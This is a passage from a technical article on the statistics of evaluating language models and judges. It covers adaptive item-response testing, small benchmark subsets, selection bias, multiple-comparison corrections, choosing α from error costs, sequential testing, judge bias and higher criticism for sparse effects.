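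An item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. Weak models pass a low-discrimination item nearly as often as strong ones do, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.

The *Fisher information* of an item is a measure of how much its result narrows down the model's ability:

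$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

An item's information reaches its maximum of a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. If a = 1 and the difficulty is three units below the model's ability, the model passes the item 95% of the time and the information falls to 18% of the maximum. Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information. After a test, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

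Items with more Fisher information are also better at separating two models of nearly equal ability. If the models' abilities differ by a small amount Δ, their chances of success on an item differ by about aP(1 − P)Δ, and they disagree by luck at a rate of about 2P(1 − P). The ratio δ²/σ² from the previous subsection is then about IΔ²/2, which is proportional to the item's information I.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built an adaptive test on this basis. They used the published answers of 102 language models to six benchmarks to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question, treating each benchmark separately, and then kept these values fixed. A new model's test always begins with the same question. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability from all its answers and selects the unused question that provides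 the most information at that ability. A right answer generally leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The score is the ability estimate after the planned number of questions.

Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six language models, using 61 to 94 pretraining checkpoints from each. They also ran two comparisons with randomly chosen questions, one scored by ordinary accuracy and the other by estimated ability. The table gives their averages, and lower is better throughout.

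| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation | Random questions, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random questions, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
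| | Adaptive questions, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

*Rank distance* is the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its rank on another that tests the same ability. Most of the improvement in rank distance came from the scoring. At 500 questions, random questions scored by accuracy had a rank distance only 0.8 higher than the adaptive test.

*Variation* adds up the rises and falls between successive stages of training and divides the total by the net change, so a model that improved steadily would score about 1. The choice of questions mattered most on this measure. Ten adaptive questions gave about as smooth a curve as 500 random ones. This result is the more relevant one for statistical power, because someone comparing two neighbouring stages needs the difference to stand out from the fluctuations.

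The test also showed progress that accuracy did not. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, the model's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising to the end.

Part of the benefit comes from avoiding faulty questions. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length. Adaptive tests can also stop as soon as they are precise enough. For another model, this took about 20 questions at the start of training but more than 80 midway.

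These gains depend on the two models differing in the general ability that the benchmark measures. The study uses a single θ for each benchmark, and a question has high discrimination if models that pass it also tend to pass the others. A narrow fault may not follow that pattern. If a compressed model fails a few easy questions that every earlier model passed, an adaptive test will rarely include them, because they carry little information about a model of that ability. An adaptive test is therefore good at detecting small differences in overall ability, but may be worse than a random sample at detecting isolated damage.

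### How well small selected sets rank models

Several other methods choose a subset of a benchmark in advance. *Anchor Points* (2023) groups questions on which earlier models behaved alike and keeps one representative of each group. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, forms its groups with item response theory.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested these two methods and two others against random sampling. They used published results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they used some models' results to choose a subset of items, then compared pairs of the remaining models. For each subset size, they looked for the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

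With ten questions, none of the methods could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 6 points on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 points on GPQA. Selection still helped at this size. On MMLU, ten random questions required a gap of 20 points, while ten chosen by tinyBenchmarks required 12.5. At about 250 questions, all the methods could order models 2 points apart, and random sampling did as well as selection on the three larger benchmarks. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the least reliable method. Nearly half of its groups then contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of the benchmark, so some representatives stood for far more questions than others.

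Models of similar size are especially hard to order. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no subset of 25 questions could reliably order them. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also much easier than reaching 80% power, since a coin toss ranks them correctly half the time. With a random sample, the true gap needs to be only 0.84 standard errors for the ranking to be right 80% of the time, and a gap of that size would reach significance in about 13% of samples.

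The results of Hofmann and colleagues are consistent with this. Their adaptive test also lost most of its advantage in rank distance by 500 questions. It kept its advantage in variation, but it selected each model's questions during the test, whereas Yauney and colleagues tested subsets fixed in advance.

The results don't count against screening for a suspected difference either. All the methods in the study are meant to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking, and a large enough random sample does that well. A set of date questions would reproduce the ranking badly, but it would still be by far the best test of whether a new version handles dates better.

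### Items chosen with old models

Selecting items from past results is also risky because the next model may not resemble the old ones. When all the earlier models failed a group of questions, their results can't show which of those questions are harder. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a new model that is better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach these questions, and the test will treat them as equally hard even if some are much harder than others. They recommend refitting the difficulty estimates regularly.

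*Anchor Points* reports that the patterns it found among earlier models did not carry over to every new model, and that its predictions were less accurate for the exceptions. Using models from several families to choose the questions helped.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, show how much an item's apparent quality depends on the models used to assess it. They ordered six models from weakest to strongest, had each answer every question 20 times, and recorded where in that order the success rate rose and how sharply. They also flagged questions whose success rate fell suspiciously far as the models got stronger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of questions when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when the models came from different developers.

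Selecting questions by these profiles separated models 17.9% better, on average, than the best rival method for each benchmark. But this comparison used the same family of models, Qwen3, both to choose the questions and to test the selection, so the improvement could well be smaller for a model from another family.

### What a selected set measures

The developer's improvement is 40 points on the date questions, about 14 points on the 145 questions that the text search found, and 2 points on the full benchmark. All three figures are correct averages over different sets of questions. Someone who applies the 14-point figure to the whole benchmark will overestimate the improvement sevenfold.

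Weighting can recover the average over the pool only if every item had some chance of selection. An item with a one-in-ten chance then gets a weight of ten. Weighting cannot correct for the 855 questions that the text search excluded, because they had no chance of selection. The 95 extra questions it found are not a random sample of the rest, because they all mention dates.

Suppose instead that the developer runs all 50 date questions and a random tenth of the other 950. An unweighted test on these 145 questions detects the improvement about 90% of the time, as before. The weighted average is now an unbiased estimate of the difference over the pool, but an imprecise one. Its standard error is 3.1 points because each of the 95 other questions counts ten times, which magnifies the chance variation in their results. A test on the weighted average would detect the 2-point difference only about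 10% of the time.

Weights can also preserve the wrong features of the pool. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) selected the half of each benchmark's questions on which success depended least on a model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, after controlling for ability. They weighted these questions so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as in the full benchmark. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within a point of each other swapped places.

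Shorter tests are noisier, so some pairs would have changed places anyway. To allow for this, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length, subjects and difficulty. In these subsets, typically only 11% to 25% of the close pairs changed places. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected and random subsets did about equally badly. Matching the subjects and difficulty of the pool was not enough to preserve the order of closely matched models, because the questions within each group still differed in which families they favoured.

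### When to use a broad set

Of these designs, only a broad, representative set works without a guess about where the difference lies. Anthropic seems to have used a broad set to find the harm from its instruction to write shorter answers. Such a set also gives the average performance that users will experience across the whole range of tasks, and it remains suitable when the next model has different weaknesses. Simon's example adds a statistical reason to use a broad set, since a small effect on most items can be easier to detect than a large effect on a few.

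When a large effect is confined to a few items, a targeted set is much more likely to detect it, provided that the evaluator has a good reason to expect the difference there. A targeted set of 50 questions is also small enough to run alongside a broad one. Simon describes a way to combine broad and targeted tests in clinical trials. Researchers split the usual 5% false alarm rate between two tests. They first test all patients, and if that finds nothing, they test only the biomarker-positive patients.

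If the developer allowed a 3% false-positive rate for the full set of 1,000 questions and 2% for the 50 date questions, the test on the date questions alone would still have about 95% power. The developer must choose the date questions before seeing any results.

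## The trade-off between missed differences and false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate that the developer split between two tests is only a convention. Lowering it reduces false alarms but misses more real differences, as in Leventhal's error calculations for different pass marks. When real differences are rare, both stricter and looser limits can have serious drawbacks.

The table shows the trade-off for 400 two-alternative trials. If the systems differ, a tenth of the trials contain a real difference and the judge is right on 80% of those, which gives an expected score of 53%. The last three columns assume that one comparison in ten is between systems that differ in this way and that the systems in the other nine are indistinguishable. Losses are expressed as multiples of the loss from one false alarm.

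| False alarm rate α | Power | Reports of a difference that are correct | Average cost if a miss costs 1 | Average cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 59% | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 33% | 42% | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 47% | 34% | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 89% | 16% | 0.46 | 0.68 |

### Choosing α from the costs of the two errors

In 1957 Jerzy Neyman, who helped to develop this kind of testing, wrote that the right level depends on circumstances that vary from problem to problem. Lakens (2019) quotes the remark and observes that social scientists nevertheless settled on always using 5%. Mudge and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose deciding first which difference would matter and how bad each error would be, and then choosing the α with the lowest total cost. Aisbett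 (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, writes this cost as

$$C_0(1-P)\,\alpha + C_1P\beta$$

where P is the proportion of comparisons with a real difference, $C_0$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_1$ is the cost of a miss. Lowering α reduces the first term but raises β, and with it the second.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model has gained a dangerous capability. After a miss, the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs. After a false alarm, the developer restricts a harmless model, and its users lose something useful until somebody corrects the mistake. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20 (an invented figure), testing at the conventional α = 5% leads to an average of 1.39 units of harm per comparison. Restricting every new model without testing would be less harmful. Nine restrictions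 in ten would be unnecessary, for an average of 0.9 units. The average harm from testing is lowest when α is about 50%.

If the two errors are equally bad, the best α is about 1%. But the loss with the test is then 0.096 units, compared with 0.1 for never restricting anything, so there is hardly any reason to run it. Changing α can't make a test this weak useful. Using a set of 100 trials in which half contain a real difference would reduce the loss in the dangerous-capability case to about 0.16 units, at an α of 10%.

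Lakens and Maier (2025) point out in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* that the usual rates of 5% false alarms and 20% misses treat a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. That is an odd default for a test of dangerous capabilities. In their example, each study compares two groups of 64 people, and any real effect is half a standard deviation. If half of 2,000 such studies examine a real effect, a false-alarm rate (α) of 5% produces 250 errors in total, while an α of 10% produces 222. If real effects are four times as common as null ones, an α of 25% produces the fewest errors.

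Nobody knows P, and people disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. Aisbett shows that an α close to optimal under one set of assumptions can lead to large losses under another, and suggests testing at several levels and attaching a different decision to each. An evaluator might collect more data when a result is significant at 20% but restrict the model only when it is significant at 1%. This won't minimize losses, but it may do better on average than an "optimal" α calculated from wrong guesses.

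A fixed 5% threshold can also be too lenient for a very large test. Suppose a difference of the expected size would give a z of about 5. A z of 2 still counts as significant, although it is about 12 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one of that size. *Justify Your Alpha* gives this problem, known as Lindley's paradox, as one of two reasons to abandon the 5% default.

### How often a reported difference is real

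The false alarm rate is the share of comparisons with no real difference that the test reports as different. Readers usually want to know the share of reported differences that are false, which can be far higher.

If 100 of 1,000 comparisons using the 400-trial test involve a real difference, then at α = 5% the test detects about 33 of them and raises 45 false alarms among the other 900, so only 42% of the differences it reports are real. At α = 20%, it detects 64 but raises 180 false alarms, and 26% of the differences it reports are real. These figures come from the screening formula, with power as the fraction of real differences kept and α as the fraction of the other comparisons let through.

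Reducing α to 1% raises the share of correct reports to 59%, but the test then misses 87 of the 100 real differences. With the enriched set, where half of the 100 trials have a real difference, a test at α = 1% detects about 76 of the 100 and raises 9 false alarms, so about 89% of its reports are correct. It also uses only a quarter as many trials per comparison.

These percentages depend on the guess that one comparison in ten involves a real difference. The proportion is probably much higher for a model compressed to 4 bits, so a significant result there deserves more trust.

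### Testing on the answers that guided the selection

An evaluator who looks for items that reveal a difference between systems can easily pick items where the results differ by chance. Suppose two supposedly different systems are the same model, which always gives the same result on 800 of 1,000 questions and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 200. The two copies will disagree on about 100 questions, roughly 50 in each direction, and McNemar's test will usually find no significant difference.

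Now the evaluator keeps only the 50 questions that copy A passed and copy B failed, and compares the copies on that set using the same answers. A wins 50 to 0, because a question was included only if A had won it. The coin-toss calculation doesn't account for this selection, so it produces a false alarm, putting the chance of such a lopsided result at less than one in a trillion. If both copies answer the 50 questions again, each will pass about 25. Keeping all 100 questions on which the copies differed would have been harmless for McNemar's test, which uses only those questions anyway.

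The same error can be much harder to spot. Suppose ten listeners guess on each of 100 pairs of recordings, and the evaluator keeps the 20 pairs with the highest scores because they seem to have audible clues. On average, the listeners will have guessed right about 144 times out of 200 on those pairs. That is 72%, more than six standard errors above chance, but new listeners would average 50% on the same pairs.

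Collecting fresh responses is often the remedy that takes the least extra work. Suppose the developer's 1,000 questions cover 20 topics, including dates, with 50 questions each. The developer could run everything once, find the topic with the largest gap, ask both versions those 50 questions again and test only the new answers. Dates would almost always show the largest gap in the first run, and the second run would detect the improvement about 98% of the time, with only 50 extra answers from each version. The false alarm rate stays at 5% because luck in the first run doesn't affect the second.

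Fresh responses do not help if the model gives the same answer every time, and even when they do help, they support a conclusion only about those 50 questions. To show that the new version is better at date questions in general, the developer needs questions that were not used to choose the topic. If the developer uses half of the 1,000 questions to choose the topic and the other half for the test, the test includes only 25 date questions, and the overall chance of success falls to about 75%.

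### Searching many groups

Testing every topic and reporting the significant ones is also a form of selection, with the same risk of false alarms as checking Anthropic's evaluations one at a time. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that 60 independent tests at the 5% level would produce three false alarms on average if there were no real differences.

Comparing several models also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six pairwise tests raised at least one false alarm in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions. This is less than the 26% expected from six independent tests, because the pairs share models.

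The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. It reduced the 19.2% to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with α divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with α divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

If the developer applies a Bonferroni correction over 20 topics, α falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the power to detect the improvement on date questions falls from 98% to about 80%. That is still far above the pooled test's 44%, and the developer does not need to know in advance which topic will improve. The correction reduces power more for weaker effects. A difference that a single test would detect 80% of the time would be detected only 41% of the time after correction for 20 tests, or 71% after correction for two. It therefore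 helps to name in advance a few topics where there is some reason to expect a difference.

Kotawala calculates that correcting for all 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard would require 2.11 times as many questions. With the correction, the number of unresolved pairs there rises from 11 to 14. Kotawala also fixes the set of comparisons before looking at any p-values, since the correction means little if the evaluator chooses which tests to count after seeing them.

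A correction for multiple comparisons can remove real differences as well as false ones. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found 5 of the 15 pairs significantly different. Three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. The paper treats the other two as noise, but a safer reading is that the evidence for them is too weak after correction. One of the three remaining differences was borderline. Under a slightly different but equally defensible statistical model, its p-value was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

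The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected fraction of reports that are false instead of the chance of any false report. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than kq/m, where q is the chosen limit, and reports the k smallest. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), 77 of 166 tests passed at q = 5%, with p-values up to 0.0228. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below about 0.0003. We should expect at most about four of the 77 to be false, but the procedure doesn't identify which ones.

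All of these methods need a list of groups to test. An evaluator without one can use a method such as higher criticism, which tests for an excess of small p-values across all items.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much power a careful search can lose. Their program tests whether question properties, such as needing several lookups in a table, are linked to a model's errors. It shuffles the labels to see how large a difference chance can produce, selects promising properties on half of the questions, and checks them on the rest. On 160 questions built for the purpose, it confirmed a large difference, with the model failing 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others.

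Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern. With the 41 properties they had defined for the benchmark LongBench v2, their program still selected at least one property in 23.0% of the repetitions. Checking on held-out questions reduced this to 8.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check gave 1.4%, so it produced fewer false alarms than their program here.

In a further simulation, the researchers made errors 10 percentage points more likely on questions with one particular property. With 115 to 160 questions in total, the program confirmed this pattern less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 percentage points for the program to find it 80% of the time. The program confirmed no patterns in two public benchmarks, but the researchers make clear that moderate ones could well exist.

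### Stopping when the result looks significant

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that evaluators often stop a run early because money runs out, a provider withdraws the model or the results so far look clear. Stopping because of the results makes false alarms more likely, since each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. If an evaluator runs up to 1,000 questions, tests after every 100 and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. With no upper limit on the number of questions, this procedure will eventually produce a false alarm.

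Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a judge should score 65% if there is a real difference. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 after each correct answer and by 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 after each wrong one. If the judge is guessing, these factors average 1, so the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound comes from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses. The evaluator can therefore check after every answer and report a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this procedure is statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit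 for accepting the null hypothesis.

If the judge's true score is 65%, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 trials on average. A fixed-length test needs 67 trials for 80% power, so allowing early stopping adds few trials on average. But some runs take much longer, and an evaluator who has to cap the number of trials needs a cap of about 100 for the early-stopping test to have 80% power.

The bet must also suit the share of trials that contain a real difference. If only a tenth do and the judge scores 53%, a bet designed for a score of 65% risks too much on each trial. The stake then usually shrinks towards zero, and it reaches 20 only about 15% of the time, however long the test runs. The evaluator can hedge by dividing the stake among bets on several possible scores. When Kotawala did this on MMLU-Pro, the test needed 2.15 times as many questions. It also left one more pair of neighbouring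 models unresolved, although an ordinary test of that pair gives a p-value of about 0.00006.

Requiring this protection for every group separately takes much more data. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that if an evaluator maintains a valid interval for each of J equally important groups and adds them up to get the overall difference, the result is at least √J times as wide as an interval from the pooled data. For 20 topics, it is at least about 4.5 times as wide, and matching the pooled interval's width takes at least about 20 times as much data. An evaluator who needs only the overall average should therefore use the pooled data.

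*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a different approach, which is to stop when a Bayesian estimate is precise enough. The conclusions then depend on the data and the prior, not on why testing stopped. That doesn't by itself limit how often a test raises false alarms, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites work showing that one kind of Bayesian test is unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions. Still, waiting for a narrow interval, wherever it lies, gives much less opportunity to stop on a lucky streak. The approach also assumes that the items come from a well-defined population, and *Knowing When to Stop* warns that choosing items adaptively may break that assumption.

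### Biased judges and superficial cues

In *signal detection theory*, the study of how people tell a signal from noise, "false alarm" also means a single wrong "yes", such as calling a human text machine-written. The statistical false alarm rate is the chance of concluding from the whole test that a judge can discriminate when the judge has no such ability.

Suppose that judge A calls 90% of machine-written texts machine-written, but also 80% of human ones. For judge B, the figures are 60% and 43%. Anyone who looks only at the machine-written texts will think A is far better. The theory separates the ability to discriminate from the tendency to say "yes":

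$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\left[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\right]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. Both judges have a d′ of about 0.44, so they discriminate equally well. A negative c means a tendency to say "yes", and c is about −1.06 for A but only about −0.04 for B.

This tendency has no effect in a forced choice between one text of each kind, where the theory predicts that both would be right about 62% of the time. The experimenter still has to randomise which text is on the left, so that a judge who always picks the left one is right only half the time.

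Yes/no judgements may be the more realistic task, because people usually encounter one text or recording at a time. Düvel and Kopiez recommend analysing them with McNemar's test when the stimuli come in matched pairs. The test compares the number of pairs in which the judge labels both stimuli correctly with the number in which the judge labels both incorrectly. It excludes pairs in which both stimuli get the same label, so a judge who says "yes" to everything contributes no evidence.

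Removing response bias does not control the statistical false alarm rate. An unbiased guesser still passes a forced-choice test at the 5% level about one time in twenty. If ten guessers each take the test, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes, so the evaluator still needs to correct for multiple tests.

Judges can also tell two models apart for reasons unrelated to capability. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one tends to write longer answers, and a judge who prefers long answers picks that model's answer 60% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, this score is more than six standard errors above chance. The test has correctly detected that the outputs differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one model is more capable. Running more trials would only make the evaluator more confident in that false conclusion.

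Remeli and Hardt tried to correct for such cues by adding answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model that turns judgements into scores. The rankings, which already agreed closely with accuracy, hardly changed. This is reassuring for ranking a varied group of models, but less so for comparing two similar ones, because the study kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least 1 point. When two models are almost equally accurate, a difference in style could easily decide the result.

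When an answer key exists, the evaluator can keep only the answer pairs in which one is right and the other wrong. In Remeli and Hardt's study, this reduced the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order on GSM8K from 7.4% to 3.4%, even though it discarded most of the data. Rankings did not improve on the two benchmarks with the fewest answer pairs, perhaps because too few remained. Without an answer key, the evaluator can compare answers of similar length, or lengthen some answers to see whether the judge's choices change.

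## Tests designed for a difference on a few unknown items

Screening, stratifying and testing topic by topic all require a way to sort the items before the results come in. Suppose an evaluator has no way to do this. Listeners hear 1,000 pairs of recordings, each with one real and one synthetic, and nobody knows which pairs, if any, contain an audible clue. If the listeners judge each pair only once, no analysis is better than counting correct answers at detecting a few pairs with clues among many without them.

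### Why one trial per item is not enough

A pair drawn at random contains a clue with probability π, so the listeners are right about it with probability $p_c = g + \pi(p_1 - g)$, as before. If the answers are independent, any particular sequence of n answers with x right ones has the probability

$$p_c^{\,x}\,(1-p_c)^{\,n-x}$$

The formula depends on the answers only through x, the number of right answers. Two sequences with the same x are therefore equally probable whatever π and $p_1$ are, so knowing *which* pairs the listeners got right adds no information about π or $p_1$.

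The formula also depends on π and $p_1$ only through $p_c$. A score of 52% fits listeners who never miss a clue that occurs in 4% of the pairs and guess on the rest, since 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.52. It also fits listeners who are right 55% of the time on 40% of the pairs and guess on the rest, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.52. A million pairs would measure the 52% very precisely but would not show which explanation is right. The same argument applies to a paired benchmark with one answer per item from each system, except that each item has four possible results instead of two, so four counts replace the single one.

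Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Sparse Binary Regression*, study the same problem because it matters in the search for rare genetic variants. They show that with one trial per item, the best test for an excess of successes simply counts the successes, and that even this test fails in large samples if the number of difference items is well below the square root of the number of items. This is the same square law that applies to pooled counts. With 10,000 items, a judge who guesses on the others must always be right on about 250 for the test to have 80% power. If the judge is reliably right on some unknown items and reliably wrong on equally many others, every answer looks like a fair coin toss, and no test can distinguish the judge from one who guesses on every item.

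A second answer to each item changes this. On a difference item, two independent answers agree with probability $p_1^2 + (1-p_1)^2$. With two alternatives, the overall rate of agreement is therefore

$$\tfrac12 + 2\pi\left(p_1 - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The score exceeds one half by $\pi(p_1 - \tfrac12)$. Dividing the agreement rate's excess over one half by twice this amount gives $p_1 - \tfrac12$, and π follows. The listeners who never miss a clue would agree with themselves on 52% of pairs, and the others on 50.2%. In practice, two answers per pair are rarely enough, because distinguishing those rates with 80% power takes about 4,800 pairs. With ten answers per pair, 100 pairs would be enough. The listeners who never miss a clue would get about four pairs right all ten times, and the others would probably have no such pairs.

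### Ten trials on each of 200 items

Suppose the evaluator plays 200 pairs ten times each. Ten pairs contain a clue that the listener never misses, and the listener guesses on the other 190. On average, 1,050 of the 2,000 answers will be right. Someone who guesses on every pair averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 1,038 right answers. The listener's pooled count reaches that number 72% of the time.

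The scores on individual pairs are much more informative. A guesser gets a given pair right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so 200 pairs would produce only 0.2 perfect scores on average. The listener who hears the clues will always produce at least ten. If the evaluator reports a difference whenever two or more pairs have perfect scores, the false alarm rate is 1.7%, and the evaluator will always report a difference for this listener.

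Each further trial per pair halves the number of perfect scores due to luck without reducing the number of real ones, but repeats leave fewer trials for new pairs. The table shows different ways to divide 2,000 answers, assuming that the listener never misses a clue and that 5% of the randomly drawn pairs contain one.

| Answers per pair | Pairs | Average number with a clue | Perfect scores required | False alarm rate | Power |
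|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,038 | 4.7% | 71% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 274 | 4.4% | 84% |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 19 | 4.9% | over 99% |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 1.7% | over 99% |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 1 | about 0.01% | over 99% |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 1 | under 0.01% | 87% |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 1 | under 0.01% | 64% |

New questions are still better for measuring an average, but a moderate number of repeats is far better than none for detecting a large difference on a few unknown items. With 100 answers per pair, the test fails only when the sample of 20 pairs contains no clue, which happens 36% of the time.

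These figures depend on the ten answers to each pair being independent. A listener who remembers a pair may give the same answer again. If that happened every time, a listener who was only guessing would get perfect scores on about 100 of the 200 pairs. A language model judge with little randomness in its output would cause the same problem.

The listener must also be guessing at random on every pair without a clue. Suppose the listener tends to pick the louder recording, and the real one is louder in half of the pairs. The listener might then be right 80% of the time on those pairs and 20% on the others. This listener cannot tell real from synthetic and averages 50%, but would still get perfect scores on about 11 pairs and zeros on about 11 others. A random guesser would get hardly any zeros, so an evaluator should compare the number of perfect scores with the number of zeros before drawing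 a conclusion. Playing many pairs once each avoids this problem, because a quirk of one pair then affects only one answer.

Finally, these tests help only if the difference affects the same items on every repeat. A server fault that garbles 5% of answers at random will hit different items each time, so no item stands out and the pooled count is again the best test.

### Four ways to combine the items

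Counting perfect scores works well when the judge never makes mistakes. For other judges, the evaluator has to choose between tests that are sensitive to different patterns. The *pooled count* adds up all the answers and works best when many items show a slight difference.

The *maximum test* uses only the item with the strongest result and applies a Bonferroni threshold, which for 200 items is 0.05/200, or 0.00025. It suits a large difference on very few items, provided that each item has enough trials. Ten trials per item are too few here, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 1/1,024, or 0.00098. The test could never detect a difference, even if all 200 items had perfect scores. Twelve trials are enough for a perfect score to pass, because its p-value is then 1/4,096, just below the threshold.

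A *mixture likelihood test* compares two explanations of the whole set of results. If the judge gets item i right $x_i$ times out of m, the ratio

$$\Lambda = \prod_i \left[(1-\pi) + \pi\left(\frac{p_1}{g}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-g}\right)^{m-x_i}\right]$$

gives how many times more probable the results are if a share π of the items have success rate $p_1$ than if the judge always guesses. No test with the same false alarm rate is more powerful when both numbers are right. With one trial per item, each right answer multiplies Λ by the same factor, so the test becomes the pooled count. With $p_1 = 1$, it becomes the count of perfect scores.

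The evaluator seldom knows π or $p_1$, though, and Donoho and Jin (2004) warn in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that wrong values can make the likelihood ratio test fail. The evaluator could instead choose the values that fit the data best, but in the model they study, the resulting likelihood ratio grows without limit as the number of tests increases, even if there is no difference. An evaluator who fits the values therefore can't take the cutoff from a standard table and should simulate guessers to find it.

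Donoho and Jin's alternative, *higher criticism*, comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the expected number, in standard errors. For the psychologist this is −0.43, and Tukey regarded 2 or more as a sign that the results were significant as a whole.

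Tukey used only the 5% level. Donoho and Jin calculate the same score at many levels and take the highest. With N p-values in ascending order, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(N)}$, the statistic is

$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le N/2} \sqrt{N}\,\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

Suppose that ten items have the p-values 0.011, 0.020, 0.032, 0.041, 0.24, 0.38, 0.52, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.93. The first five give these scores:

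| i | p-value | Share of p-values this small or smaller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.3 | 4.82 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.4 | 5.73 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.93 |

Higher criticism is therefore 5.73. This value comes from the fourth row, where four p-values are at or below 0.041, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. If there were no real differences, ten independent tests would reach 5.73 about 3% of the time, so the result is significant at the 5% level, even though none of the ten p-values meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

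Nearly nine in ten of those false alarms would come from a single very small p-value, not from a cluster like this one. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a modified version that leaves out the scores for p-values below 1/N. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), gives simulated cutoffs for 1,000 tests. At the 5% level, the cutoffs are 4.77 for the original version and 3.17 for the modified one. At the 1% level, they are 10.08 and 3.95.

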